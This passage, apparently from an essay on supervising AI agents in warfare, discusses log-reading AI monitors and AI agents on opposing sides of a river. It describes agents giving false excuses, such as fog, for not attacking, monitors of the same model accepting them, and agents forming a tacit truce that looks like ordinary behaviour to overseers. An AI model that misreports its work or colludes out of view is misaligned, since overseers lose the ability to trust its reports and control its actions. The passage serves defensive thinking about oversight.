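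Many armies will want another AI system to read the logs, because people can't read them all. If that system uses the same model as the agent, it may accept the agent's excuses for holding fire, such as fog 30 nights in a row. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* found that fixed rules and language models tended to miss different cases, which is a reason to use both. A fixed rule could simply count the missing attacks, regardless of the agent's explanation.

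Checking each agent separately won't solve the problem either. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) warns that agents that are safe individually can form an unsafe system, and that coordination may look like ordinary interaction even to an overseer who sees every message. On the river, the agents may not exchange any messages, so an officer who counts the enemy brigades from reconnaissance photographs, without help from either AI system, may notice the truce before anyone reading the logs does.
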